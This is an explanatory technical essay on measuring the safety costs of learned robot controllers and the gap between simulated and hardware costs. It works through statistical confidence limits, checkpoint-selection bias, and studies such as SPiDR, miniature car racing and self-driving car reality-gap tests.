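The Robot Air Hockey Challenge of 2023 was an early attempt to rank robot controllers on safety as well as skill. Teams wrote controllers for a seven-jointed industrial arm that plays air hockey. In *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge*, Liu, Günster and colleagues (2024) report scoring safety in episodes of up to 500 steps, or ten seconds. Moving the mallet outside its permitted area or height added 3 penalty points, breaking a joint position limit added 2, breaking a joint speed limit added 1, and slow computation added between 0.5 and 2. An entry counted as deployable if it received at most 500 points over 1,000 episodes.

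That rule is an expected-cost budget of 0.5 per episode. An entry could break the mallet limits in one episode out of six and still count as deployable if it broke no other limits. Within an episode, a violation counts the same however long it lasts.

Entries in a better safety class ranked above all those in a worse one. The team RL3_polimi had the third-highest success score in the qualifying round, but its 920 penalty points put it below every deployable entry. One of those deployable entries had no penalty points but never scored a goal in the hitting task, which is why the reward should be published next to the cost. The choice of task also matters. RL3_polimi's entry, which used separately learned skills, collected 920 points when hitting the puck and only 1.5 when defending.

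The tournament gives a good reason to freeze all the software around a policy. In the first round, the team Air-HocKIT had a faulty implementation and collected between 93.5 and 358 points per 15-minute game. After the team fixed it, it collected between 3 and 17.

All of these points came from a simulator that the organisers had modified with disturbances, tracking losses and other differences from the teams' version. The top three teams then played on real arms, in games that didn't count towards the ranking. The organisers tuned the controllers by hand and added a safety layer that checked each action. If the mallet flipped over, the layer moved the arm back to its initial position and restarted the episode. Every team did considerably worse on the real arms than in simulation. Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue that their modified simulator closely predicts real results. The real games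 are weak evidence for that claim about safety, because the organisers had changed the controllers and the safety layer prevented some of the violations that a test would need to count.

### One policy or a training method?

Rerunning a training method with a different seed produces a different policy. Trials of one policy provide evidence about that policy, which is all a customer needs if their robot will run it. A researcher who claims that the method produces safe policies needs to test policies trained with several seeds, because the claim also covers policies that haven't been trained yet.

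Five seeds with ten trials each make fifty runs, but they are not fifty independent observations of the method. Let s be the standard deviation of the expected cost between seeds and w the standard deviation between trials of one policy. With S seeds and n trials for each, the standard error of the overall mean is

√( s²/S + w²/(S·n) ).

For s = 4, w = 5, S = 5 and n = 10, the standard error is 1.92. Treating the fifty runs as independent would give about 0.91, less than half the correct value. Running a hundred trials per seed would reduce the standard error only to 1.80, while ten seeds with five trials each would reduce it to 1.45 with no extra trials. For a claim about a method, hardware time is usually better spent on more seeds than on more trials per seed.

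As and colleagues report the mean and standard error across five seeds. Seeds are the right unit for their claim about a method, but five of them still give a wide interval. RAMU's success rate was 12% with a standard error of 4.8 points, so its 95% interval extends about 13 points either way. Ankile and colleagues trained each real-world policy once, and they state that their error bars show variation between trials, not between training runs.

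Similar dependence can occur within a run. In the simulated benchmark *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a robot does one job after another without a reset, so each job depends on the state the previous one left behind. *HolidayFactory 1.0* recommends treating the whole run as the unit or modeling the dependence, and warns that the usual correction is unreliable for few runs. Likewise, the 1,000 steps of a car trial are one observation of cumulative cost.

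### Picking which checkpoint to test

A training run saves many versions of the policy, called checkpoints, and their performance keeps fluctuating after the average has levelled off. Someone has to choose one for the robot. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, describe the usual practice as cherry-picking, where people take checkpoints with a high simulated reward and try them on the robot until one works.

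Using the same trials to select a checkpoint and estimate its cost can make it look safer than it is. For example, an engineer might run a few trials on each of ten checkpoints that all have a true hardware cost of 6, against a budget of 5. If each measured mean has a standard error of 2 and the errors are normally distributed, the lowest of the ten means will be about 2.9 on average. The chance that at least one mean is within budget is about 98%, even though every checkpoint's true cost exceeds it.

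Once a checkpoint has been chosen from trial results, its cost should be estimated only from new trials. The same applies to any setting tuned on the robot, such as the safety penalty that As and colleagues lower until the measured cost closely matches the budget. There too, a lucky set of trials can end the tuning too early and make the estimate misleading.

Choosing in simulation avoids this bias because the hardware trials play no part in the choice, but simulation may be a poor guide. Khor and Weng ran 13 checkpoints of a walking policy on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and ranked them by the reward they earned while stepping in place. Training reward correlated negatively with this ranking. Rewards from a second simulator matched it slightly better, with a rank correlation below 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

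Khor and Weng then tried a pessimistic score. They took the states the robot visited in simulation, allowed their frequencies to shift by a limited amount, and calculated the worst average reward such a shift could cause. The correlation rose to 0.55 at the best limit, but they needed the hardware ranking to know which limit was best. They also ranked checkpoints by reward, not cost, so a ranking by safety might look different.

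The simplest rule is to choose in advance which checkpoint to evaluate. For their simulated experiments, Ankile and colleagues used the final checkpoint after a fixed number of training steps. This may miss a better policy, but it makes the result a fair estimate of the performance the training procedure produces.

### A confidence limit from five costs

Suppose the budget is 5 and five trials of one frozen policy give costs of 2, 0, 5, 1 and 12. The mean is 4, which is within budget, but it could be low by chance. A one-sided 95% upper limit accounts for this. If the engineer repeated the whole experiment many times and recalculated the limit each time, at least 95% of the limits would be at or above the true expected cost.

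The usual rule is Student's t. The squared distances of the five costs from their mean add up to 94. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of trials, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 4.85. The standard error is 4.85/√5 = 2.17. For five trials the multiplier is 2.13, so the upper limit is

4 + 2.13 × 2.17 ≈ 8.6.

The trials do not establish whether the policy is within its budget. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the engineer would need about 66 trials to bring the limit down to 5.

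If the engineer had stopped after four trials, the policy would have passed, because the costs 2, 0, 5 and 1 have a mean of 2 and an upper limit of 4.5. That limit was low because the data did not yet contain a bad run, and the policy failed once the fifth trial was included. The number of trials also has to be fixed in advance because someone who checks after every trial and stops at the first pass has several chances to pass by luck.

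Student's t assumes that the costs follow a normal distribution, or that there are enough trials for their mean to do so. Safety costs are often skewed, with many small values and a few very large ones. If a sample misses the large ones, its mean and standard deviation are both too low, so the upper limit is too low and the policy looks safer than it is. The jamming policy, for example, has a cost of 250 in one run out of ten and an expected cost of 25. Five trials will all have zero cost 59% of the time, and Student's t then gives an upper limit of zero. The limit therefore falls below the expected cost in 59% of experiments, rather than the intended 5%.

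Engineers can stop trials early by using a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks of the results. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cites a sequential test for success rates that reduced the number of trials by up to 32%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to measurements other than success or failure, as cumulative cost requires. These tests compare policies, so checking one policy against a fixed budget needs a version designed for it.

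### When no trial has a violation

A good policy may complete every trial without a violation. Student's t is no use in that case, but we can still calculate an exact upper confidence limit on the probability of a violation, assuming only that the trials are independent and run under the same conditions. If each trial has probability p of containing a violation, the probability that n trials contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the p that makes this equal to 0.05, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

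| Clean trials | Violation probability could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

*Physical AI* gives a slightly different figure for 20 successes in 20 trials, a success rate of at least 83.2%, or failures in at most 16.8% of runs. It uses the lower end of a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% error equally between its two ends. Either figure is correct if the report states which type of interval it uses.

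Five clean car trials are therefore compatible with a crash in nearly half of all runs. Running more trials is often practical. At 20 seconds of driving and two minutes of resetting per trial, 59 trials take about two hours and twenty minutes. The limit also depends on what is being estimated. If five seeds each give ten clean trials, counting them as fifty independent runs gives an upper limit of 6%. But there are only five observations of how often training produces a policy that fails such a ten-trial test, so the upper limit on that rate is 45%.

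Comparing two policies takes even more trials. With ten trials, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way, according to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies. *Physical AI* estimates that an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 trials per policy. Running both policies from the same starting conditions can reduce the number of trials needed. Hard starting conditions tend to raise the cost of both policies, so the difference in cost varies less than either cost does.

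### A limit without assumptions about the shape

Some limits on the expected cost hold for any distribution, as long as the costs have a known range. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) lists three sources for them: Hoeffding's inequality, Bernstein's inequality and newer methods based on betting. Hoeffding's is the simplest. For n independent trials with costs between 0 and R, the 95% upper limit is the sample mean plus

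R · √( ln(20) / (2n) ).

If each step costs between 0 and 1 and a trial has 1,000 steps, R is 1,000. With ten trials, the margin is 1,000 × √(2.996/20) ≈ 387. If the budget is 5, no policy can pass under this limit, even one with zero cost in all ten trials. Reducing the margin to 5 would take about 60,000 trials. Bernstein's inequality also uses the spread of the costs, which helps when there are hundreds of trials. With ten trials its margin is larger, and a common version adds about 956 even if all ten costs are the same.

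A better formula would lower the limit on expected cost from 387 to 259, but that would not solve the problem. Ten clean trials limit the violation probability to about 26%, and a violating run can cost at most 1,000. No method that is valid for every distribution of costs between 0 and 1,000 can give a lower limit from ten clean trials. A policy that cost 1,000 in just under 26% of runs and nothing in the others would get through ten trials without a violation slightly more than 5% of the time, so the limit has to cover it.

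The Student's t limit of 8.6 is so much lower because it assumes that such policies do not exist. Sometimes an engineer can justify a narrower range. If the operator ends each trial at the first contact and records a 1, the cost of a trial is either 0 or 1, and the exact limits for violations apply. These limits bound the probability of contact rather than the original cost, but ten or sixty trials can provide some information about that probability. Another option is to use information from other sources, such as simulated runs.

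### What a report should contain

Many robotics papers don't report how many trials they ran. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found a trial count in only 70. Kress-Gazit and colleagues show why success percentages need to be reported with counts. Two pancake-flipping policies succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 runs, which left an 11% probability that the second was better. Ten times as many runs at the same rates would leave almost no doubt that the first was better.

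For a safety claim, readers need:

- **The policy:** the training method, the seed and the checkpoint, how someone chose it, and how many others they tried on the robot.
- **The cost:** the formula, the discount factor if there is one, the control rate, the run length and the budget.
- **The conditions:** the starts and commands, how they compare with those in training, the dates, the order of the policies, and whether the operator knew which one was running.
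- **Every trial's cost:** with five or ten trials, the full list fits on one line and lets readers see any skew.
- **Events:** the number of runs with a violation, the falls, operator stops, discarded trials and damage, with a short description and video of each bad run.
- **The limit:** its confidence level, the method behind it, and whether it counts trials of one policy or training seeds.

For the worked example, the result could read: "We tested one policy (seed 3, final checkpoint) in five trials of 1,000 steps each, with random starts and no early stops. The undiscounted costs were 2, 0, 5, 1 and 12, with violations in four of the five trials. The mean cost was 4, and the one-sided 95% upper limit by Student's t was 8.6, which may be too low because the costs look skewed. This limit is above the budget of 5, so we have not established compliance."

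## Comparing hardware cost with simulated cost

Suppose the simulator had predicted an expected cost of 3 for the policy in the five-trial example. The trials averaged 4, so the measured cost gap is 1. The simulator may underestimate the cost slightly, or the hardware runs may have lasted longer than the simulated ones. The gap may also be due to chance, because costs as scattered as 2, 0, 5, 1 and 12 can easily average 4 when the true expected cost is 3. An engineer has to rule out unequal run lengths and chance before attributing the gap to the simulator.

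### What has to match

Both costs must come from the same cost code, with the same run length, discount factor and number of steps per second.

Start states and commands need the same care. When As and colleagues trained the Go1, they held each velocity command for 1,000 control steps and then reversed it. A 1,000-step run contains one command, so ten runs contain only ten. If several of those are hard turns, the hardware cost could exceed a simulated average over thousands of commands, even if the simulator is accurate. To avoid this, an engineer can record the start states and commands of the hardware trials and replay them in simulation.

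Delay and sensor noise are properties of the robot, so the cost they add is a real part of the gap between hardware and simulation. A car at 3 m/s travels 15 cm during a 50-millisecond delay, so a policy trained in a simulator without delay will tend to brake late on hardware. The engineer can measure the added cost by running the policy in simulation twice, once as in training and once with the robot's measured delay and noise. Suppose the cost is 20 in the training simulator, 26 with delay and noise added, and 30 on the robot. The gap is 10, with 6 from delay and noise and 4 from something else, and all of it counts toward the budget.

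Some researchers keep the delay the same in every test. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared simulated and real tests of a small car and ran its driving software on the same workstation for both. The car received a command about every 50 milliseconds. A constant delay makes it easier to trace a difference to the sensors or the motors, but the result may not hold for a car that runs the software on a slower onboard computer.

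### Sign before size

The sign of the cost gap matters more than its size. A gap of −15 means the robot was safer on hardware than simulation predicted, so a less cautious policy could have collected more reward. A positive gap can put the robot over its cost limit, especially since training tends to leave little margin below it.

A positive gap matters relative to the slack between the simulated cost and the budget, and ratios are a poor measure of this. With a budget of 25, a cost that rises from 0.02 to 0.4 is still negligible despite growing twentyfold, while a rise from 24 to 30 is only 25% but exceeds the budget. Averages can also mislead, since gaps of +12 and −12 average to zero.

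The sign is also easier to establish than the size. For the single policy above, a two-sided 95% interval by Student's t puts the gap between about −5 and 7, so even the sign is unknown. (A gap below −3 is impossible, since the hardware cost can't be negative.) Testing policies from several training seeds helps, provided that the engineer subtracts each policy's own simulated cost from its hardware cost. Here is an invented example with five seeds:

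| Seed | Simulated cost | Hardware cost | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 31 | 7 |
| 2 | 25 | 29 | 4 |
| 3 | 23 | 40 | 17 |
| 4 | 25 | 27 | 2 |
| 5 | 24 | 33 | 9 |

All five gaps are positive. If positive and negative gaps were equally likely, this would happen about 3% of the time (1 in 32). The simulator therefore probably underestimates the cost of policies trained this way. The average gap is 7.8, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 15, which is too wide to determine how much margin the next policy needs.

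### The SPiDR trials on two robots

As and colleagues compared simulated and hardware cost for policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation and with their own method, SPiDR, which adds a penalty to the cost wherever the randomised simulators predict different next states for the robot. They used five seeds per method and ran each policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1, giving each method 25 runs on the car and 50 on the Go1.

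Domain randomisation met the cost budget in simulation but exceeded it on hardware, while SPiDR met it on both robots. As and colleagues describe the violations as dramatic, but they show the hardware costs only in charts, so the text doesn't state how much higher the cost of domain randomisation was on hardware than in simulation.

On the car, the safer SPiDR policies earned more reward than the policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation, although one would expect their slower driving to hurt performance. The SPiDR policies stopped where they should, while the others often overshot the goal. The excess speed of those other policies seems to have hurt both their safety and their performance. On the Go1, policies from both methods earned less reward on hardware than in simulation, but the loss was about the same for each, so SPiDR's caution did not noticeably harm the robot's walking.

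To check whether the result depended on the learning algorithm, As and colleagues repeated the Go1 experiment. They had first used soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from a store of past experience, and now used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from fresh runs and is common in robotics. In both experiments, domain randomisation met the budget only in simulation, while SPiDR also met it on the robot.

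They also tried a simpler remedy on the car, training in simulation with a stricter budget of 7.5 or 0. The hardware cost fell but stayed above the real budget. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm found no policy that met it even in simulation.

The comparison with RAMU is harder to interpret. RAMU's policies fell in most of their Go1 trials, while SPiDR completed every trial without a fall. However, RAMU handles modelling errors through pessimistic estimates of future reward and cost rather than domain randomisation. As and colleagues ran it with its default settings and think it fell mainly because it lacked domain randomisation. They suggest that RAMU might transfer better with domain randomisation added, but they did not test this. The result is therefore evidence against RAMU in its published form, but weaker evidence about pessimistic estimates in general.

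### What five trials can settle

Five trials can be enough to show that a policy exceeds its cost budget, d. Costs are never negative, so if the expected cost is at most d, at most half of trials can have a cost of 2d or more, because a larger share would by itself raise the average above d. The probability that five independent trials all have costs of at least 2d is then at most (½)⁵, or about 3%. With a budget of 25, five trials with costs of 50 or more are good evidence of a violation, whatever the distribution of costs.

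A few trials can establish that a policy greatly exceeds its cost budget. Showing that a policy meets its budget takes more, because even five clean trials leave a high crash rate possible. The failure of domain randomisation is therefore the better supported of the SPiDR study's two findings. The same result with PPO and on two very different robots supports it further.

The claim about SPiDR has weaker support. The averages over five seeds are good evidence that its policies incur much lower cost than the others under the tested conditions, but they don't show that any one policy would stay within budget over hundreds of runs. They may also understate SPiDR's cost, because As and colleagues tuned its penalty on the same robots.

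Five trials also cannot show why the hardware cost differs from the simulated cost. The car may have slid because the simulator ignored tyre forces, or it may have braked late because of delay, and the total cost would be the same in both cases.

### A second simulator in place of the robot

As and colleagues also ran sim-to-sim tests on six tasks.

| Task | What the cost limits | What differed in testing |
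|---|---|---|
| Point robot among vases | Contact, moving vases, hazard zones | Joint damping, mass |
| Cart-pole swing-up | Cart position | Length of the pole |
| Two-legged walker | Joint speed | Length of the torso |
| Four-legged runner | Joint position | Torso density, friction, strength of some leg motors |
| Humanoid | Joint position | Friction, strength of the knee motors |
| Race car | Collisions, leaving the arena | Tyre forces and motor dynamics |

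Policies trained with domain randomisation exceeded the budget in all six tests, as did policies trained in a single simulator without randomisation. SPiDR stayed within the budget in all six. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the cart-pole, the walker, the runner and the humanoid, but it exceeded the budget on the race car. SPiDR also stayed within the budget in a version of the cart-pole task where the policy received only small greyscale images.

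They measured the underestimation directly by subtracting each policy's cost in the training simulator from its cost in the test simulator. In every task, the training simulator underestimated the cost by more with domain randomisation than with SPiDR. A chart shows the amounts, again without printed values.

For the race car, the experimenters changed the equations, whereas for the other five tasks they changed numbers in the equations, such as a length or a mass. Randomising a number more widely doesn't make up for a missing equation. When As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle parameter in steps from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, the policies still exceeded the cost budget in the test simulator. The wider range let the policies practise on weaker and stronger cars, but the training simulator still didn't model the tyre forces.

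A second simulator can show whether a policy depends on a particular detail. If an engineer changes only the pole's length and the cost doubles, the change in length caused the increase. The engineer can then lengthen the pole gradually to find the length at which the policy exceeds its cost budget, and decide whether the real pole could be that long. The same search on hardware would take days and damage equipment.

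Two simulators can agree with each other and both be wrong if they omit the same effects. Both race car simulators are bicycle models, so neither can represent weight shifting onto the outer tyres in a bend, or a car pulling to one side because one tyre is worn. Unless someone adds them, both will also omit battery drain, dusty patches of floor and moments when the cameras lose track of the car.

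Using several simulators can be better than using one. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tested a lane-keeping system in two general-purpose driving simulators and prioritized failures that appeared in both. The combination predicted failures in a digital twin, a simulator that copies a particular vehicle, better than either simulator did alone. The test did not include the physical car, so the comparison missed anything the twin left out.

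### Laps of a miniature race car

An earlier racing experiment provides the kind of numbers that the SPiDR charts lack. In *Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality*, Chisari, Liniger and colleagues (2020) trained policies to race a 1:43 scale car around an 18-metre track with 13 turns and solid walls. The car reaches more than 3 m/s, and overhead cameras measure its position 100 times a second. Training took 50 hours of simulated driving. The researchers set track limits just inside the walls and counted how many seconds per lap the car spent beyond those limits.

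The study compared plain SAC with two versions that add a smoothing penalty, one on the policy network's weights and the other on its outputs. The benchmark was model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the car to plan a short way ahead at every step and does not learn a policy.

| Controller | Violation per lap, simulation | Violation per lap, real car | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, output penalty | 0.017 s | 1.07 s | 1.05 s |
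| SAC, plain | 0.036 s | 2.15 s | 2.11 s |
| MPC | 0.086 s | 1.53 s | 1.44 s |
| SAC, weight penalty | 0.090 s | 1.79 s | 1.70 s |

Every gap is positive, and the real violations are 18 to 63 times the simulated ones. Chisari and colleagues randomised the dynamics in both training and the simulated test, so randomisation did not prevent the simulation from underestimating violations. It was still necessary, because policies trained without it could not complete a lap of the real track.

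The simulated and real figures may not be directly comparable. Chisari and colleagues define the simulated violation as time spent less than 2 cm from a wall, but don't say whether the same margin applies to the real laps. For MPC, they cite one paper for the simulated controller and another for the real one, so the two figures may not belong to the same controller. Real walls also stop or slow the car, whereas the training simulator ended a run only once the car had strayed far off the track, so a single mistake on hardware can add much more time near the wall. These differences might account for part of the gap, but changing the margin by a centimetre or so would need to have a very large effect to explain a factor of 60.

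Laps also vary in duration. Real laps averaged 10.57 seconds for MPC and 13.18 seconds for SAC with the weight penalty. MPC has less violation per lap, but its violations take up a slightly larger share of driving time, 14.5% compared with 13.6% for SAC.

Chisari and colleagues then let the policy with the output penalty continue learning on the real car for three hours. Its performance got worse at first, then recovered. By the end, violations had fallen from 1.07 to 0.44 seconds per lap, and the average lap was 0.42 seconds faster. They summarise the drop in violations as 50%, though these figures give 59%. Violations on the real car were still about 26 times the original simulated figure.

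### When the simulator is too pessimistic

In the racing and SPiDR experiments, simulated cost was lower than hardware cost. Tests of small self-driving cars show that it can also be higher, even for the same car on the same track.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, drove a 1:16 scale car around an 11-metre track and compared it with a digital twin. They tested three kinds of neural network that steered from camera images and had learned from a human driver rather than by reinforcement learning. All of them completed 50 clean laps both on the real track and in simulation. The researchers then degraded the camera images with noise, blur, fog and other effects, and scored each lap from 0 (no failure) to 15 (leaving the track for good in the first sector). Across 285 combinations of network, effect and strength, the real and simulated scores were the same for 58%, worse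 on the real car for 27%, and worse in simulation for 15%.

The results were different for deliberate attacks, in which Stocco and colleagues added a faint pattern to the images, designed to push the steering to one side. Of the 36 attacks, 20 had equally severe results in simulation and on the real car, and the other 16 were worse in simulation. One network failed under 8 of 12 attacks in simulation and none on the track. The researchers suggest that real images are too variable and noisy for such a precise pattern to work well.

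Stocco and colleagues trained a separate network for each world, so these percentages reflect differences between policies as well as between worlds and are not strictly cost gaps. They also ran each combination only once per world, so some of the 42% that disagreed might have disagreed between two runs on the same car.

They also found that steering commands had statistically indistinguishable distributions in simulation and on the real car, yet the cars' positions on the track differed. Checking that a policy chooses similar actions on the robot is therefore no substitute for measuring cost. Of 86 combinations that passed in simulation, 25 failed on the real car. Testing only the combinations for which the network's steering predictions were most uncertain in simulation would have found 21 of these failures with about half the trials. The researchers chose this uncertainty measure after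 finding that position on the track did not work, so the measure needs checking on new data.

The later study by Lambertenghi and colleagues avoids the problem of separate networks by running the same driving software in simulation and on hardware. One version steered by camera, using a network trained on real images. The other detected obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

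| Course | Software | Failures in simulation | Failures on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | Camera | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | Depth sensor | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | Camera | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Depth sensor | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With the camera software, the simulator greatly overestimated failures on one course and greatly underestimated them on the other. There were few runs, so a split as extreme as three failures against none would occur by chance one time in ten if the course were equally hard in simulation and on hardware. The split of five against none is much harder to attribute to chance.

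To find the cause of the four real failures with the depth sensor, Lambertenghi and colleagues also gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The car then completed all eight runs in both simulation and reality, so the failures came from perception. The simulated dynamics were also poor, with a left-turn radius 45% too small. The planner could evidently correct for this large steering error on this course, so it did not cause a difference in failures between simulation and reality.

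In another kind of test, called mixed reality, a real car drives on a real floor while a program draws simulated obstacles into its sensor data. The car failed as many times as it did in the tests with solid obstacles on every course in the table. It can't damage itself on a drawn obstacle, so mixed reality is a good step between simulation and solid obstacles for robots that rely on cameras.

### Agreement in value and agreement in ranking

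A simulator can give costs close to the hardware costs (agreement in value) or order policies correctly from safest to least safe (agreement in ranking). Both are useful, and a simulator can do one without the other.

Consider three invented policies with a budget of 25.

| Policy | Simulated cost | Hardware cost | Within budget in simulation? | Within budget on the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
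| A | 8 | 20 | yes | yes |
| B | 16 | 30 | yes | no |
| C | 24 | 40 | yes | no |

The policies rank in the same order in simulation and on the robot. The Pearson correlation between simulated and hardware cost is exactly 1, because the hardware cost equals 10 plus 1.25 times the simulated cost in every row. But all three policies pass in simulation and only A passes on the robot, a difference that a paper reporting only the correlation would miss.

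Choosing the policy with the most reward within the budget can make matters worse. Riskier policies tend to earn more reward, so an engineer who chooses this way will often pick C, which has the highest hardware cost of the three. If the same straight line held for new policies, a simulated budget of 12 would be strict enough, because the predicted hardware cost would be 10 + 1.25 × 12 = 25. But finding that line requires hardware trials.

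Suppose three other policies have simulated costs of 20, 21 and 22 and hardware costs of 22, 21 and 20. The simulator reverses their ranking, but no simulated cost is off by more than 2, and the simulator correctly predicts whether each policy stays within the budget. Picking the wrong policy as the safest would do little harm.

The racing results fall somewhere in between. In simulation, plain SAC had the second-lowest violations of the four controllers, but on the real car it had the highest. It also had the jerkiest motor commands. Chisari and colleagues argue that rapid inputs cause effects that their simulator left out, such as weight shifting between the wheels. Ranking the four controllers by how jerky their motor commands were in simulation gives the same order as ranking them by real violations, while ranking them by simulated violations does not. Jerkiness is still not a reliable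 predictor, because a fifth controller, trained with a penalty on its actions in the reward, had the smoothest motor commands of all and did so badly on the real car that the team left it out of the results.

Simulated and real results differed more sharply for the small self-driving car. On the course with obstacles around a bend, the depth-sensor software ranked above the camera software in simulation but below it on the real car.

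The type of agreement an engineer needs between simulated and hardware cost depends on the decision. A rough ranking is enough to choose which of twenty policies should get the limited hardware trials. In the racing experiment, the controller with the lowest simulated violation was also the best on the real car, even though the simulated figure was too low by a factor of 63. To decide whether that controller may run under a fixed budget, the engineer has to know how far the hardware cost could exceed the simulated cost, which a ranking doesn't show.

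## Why simulated cost comes out too low, and how much margin to add

A policy's cost is often higher on hardware than in the simulator it was trained in, as it was for the racing cars and the Go1, even though a simulator's errors could make its estimate too high or too low. One reason is that simulators leave out effects that make a robot harder to control. Averaging over many simulated robots can also hide the few that do badly, and training favours policies whose cost the simulator underestimates.

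### Effects that the simulator leaves out

The car model that As and colleagues used for training ignores the forces between tyre and ground, so the simulated car can't slide wide in a fast turn. Many omissions like this make a policy look safer in simulation than it is on hardware, because slipping, delay, worn gears and sensor noise all make precise control harder. A few omissions make it look less safe. Without rolling resistance, for example, a simulated car takes longer to stop than the real one.

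Domain randomisation can't add an effect that the simulator leaves out, because it varies only the parameters that the simulator has. Automatic domain randomisation can't either. It adjusts the parameter ranges during training, but *Physical AI* points out that it adapts only the parameters that someone selected.

Widening the throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make the race car's policies safe, because the throttle parameter controls how fast the car can drive, and no setting makes the training car slide. As and colleagues accept that wider ranges may improve safety on some problems, but conclude that training must also be deliberately pessimistic when the policy has to be safe.

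Widening the range may even allow the fast cars to incur more cost. Half of the added cars are weaker than any in the old range, and these slow cars probably incur little cost, which lowers the average and leaves more of the budget for the fast cars.

### Averages that hide a bad car

Suppose a policy has a cost of 15 on nine simulated cars and 115 on a tenth, which has weak brakes. The average is 25, which meets a budget of 25. The cost gap is 90 if the real car resembles the tenth and −10 if it resembles one of the others.

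These gaps average zero over the ten cars, so averaging doesn't make the simulated cost too low for a robot drawn at random from the same range. But the engineer has one robot, and the average doesn't show how much the cost varies from robot to robot. Reporting the highest cost among the simulated cars alongside the mean would show this.

### Training favours underestimated costs

Now suppose that half of all cars pull slightly to the left and half to the right. Passing an obstacle on its left costs 20 for a car that pulls right, towards the obstacle, and 0 for a car that pulls left. Passing on the right reverses these costs. Each route has an expected cost of 10 over all cars.

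An engineer trains a policy on three cars drawn at random and chooses the route with the lower simulated cost. One time in four, all three cars pull to the same side, and that cost is 0. Otherwise, two pull to one side and one to the other, and it is 6.7. The chosen route's simulated cost therefore averages 5, half its true cost of 10. The estimate for each route is unbiased, but choosing the lower estimate makes the result too low on average. With 100 cars, the average rises to about 9.2.

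*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this effect the simulation optimisation bias. It shows that a policy optimised for reward on a finite sample of simulators will, on average, do worse than its simulated score, even if the errors in the simulators' parameters are unbiased. The same argument applies to cost, except that the simulated value comes out too low. According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review of the field, the bias is measured for a target robot from the same distribution as the simulators. The bias can therefore exist even when the simulators omit nothing. Adding simulators reduces it, but can't reduce an error that they all share.

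Training with a cost limit tends to bring the policy's cost right up to that limit, so even a tiny error can put the policy over it. As and colleagues prove this with a small example in which a robot makes one choice at the start and then stays permanently in one of two states. One state gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the other gives neither. The table uses an error of 5 percentage points and a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the total discounted cost of ending up in the costly state 99.

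| Action | Chance of the costly state, simulated | Chance of the costly state, real | Simulated cost | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 60% | 54.45 | 59.4 |
| B | 50% | 55% | 49.5 | 54.45 |

The budget is 54.45. Training chooses A, which earns the most reward and just meets the budget in simulation, but its cost on hardware is 9% over budget. B would have been safe. All the simulators in this example are identical, so averaging does not cause the failure. A smaller error would still violate the constraint, because the proof sets the budget at the simulated cost of A.

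### From one-step errors to a cost gap

In Lemma 4.1, As and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the discounted hardware cost, starting from the simulator's error in a single step.

If a run follows the simulator for the first t steps and the real robot after that, its expected cost is the hardware cost at t = 0 and approaches the simulated cost as t grows. Moving the switch one step later replaces one real step with a simulated one, which changes where the robot is at step t + 1 and therefore the cost from then on. Adding up these changes in expected cost over every t gives the difference between the simulated and hardware costs.

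Let V(s) be the expected discounted cost on the real robot from state s onwards. Replacing the step at time t changes the run's expected cost by γᵗ⁺¹ times the difference between the average of V over the simulated next states and its average over the real ones. If the simulated next states are close to the real ones, and V changes gradually from state to state, this difference is small. Summing over all steps gives

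C(π) under p* ≤ E[C(π) under p̂] + γL_C/(1 − γ) · E[D_W(p̂, p*)].

The terms are:

- **C(π) under p\***: the hardware cost.
- **E[C(π) under p̂]**: the simulated cost, averaged over the randomised simulators.
- **D_W(p̂, p\*)**: the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, after the same action in the same state. It is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the simulated next states to give them the same distribution as the real ones. If the simulator and the robot each have only one possible next state, it is the distance between those two states.
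- **The second E**: an average over the simulators and over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. Step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, so the weights add up to 1.
- **L_C**: the Lipschitz constant of V, which is the most that V can change per unit of distance between two states.
- **γ/(1 − γ)**: the effect of errors accumulating over the run. For γ = 0.99 it is 99.

Suppose the simulator misplaces the car by 1 mm at each step, and L_C is 50 per metre, so shifting the car by 1 cm changes its future cost by at most 0.5. The cost gap is then at most 99 × 50 × 0.001 = 4.95.

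### The scale of the per-step penalty

SPiDR uses the lemma by adding a penalty to the cost at each step. If the cumulative cost, including the penalties, meets the budget, the hardware cost should meet it too. The penalty given by As and colleagues is γL_C/(1 − γ) times the largest Wasserstein distance among the simulators. This penalty is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

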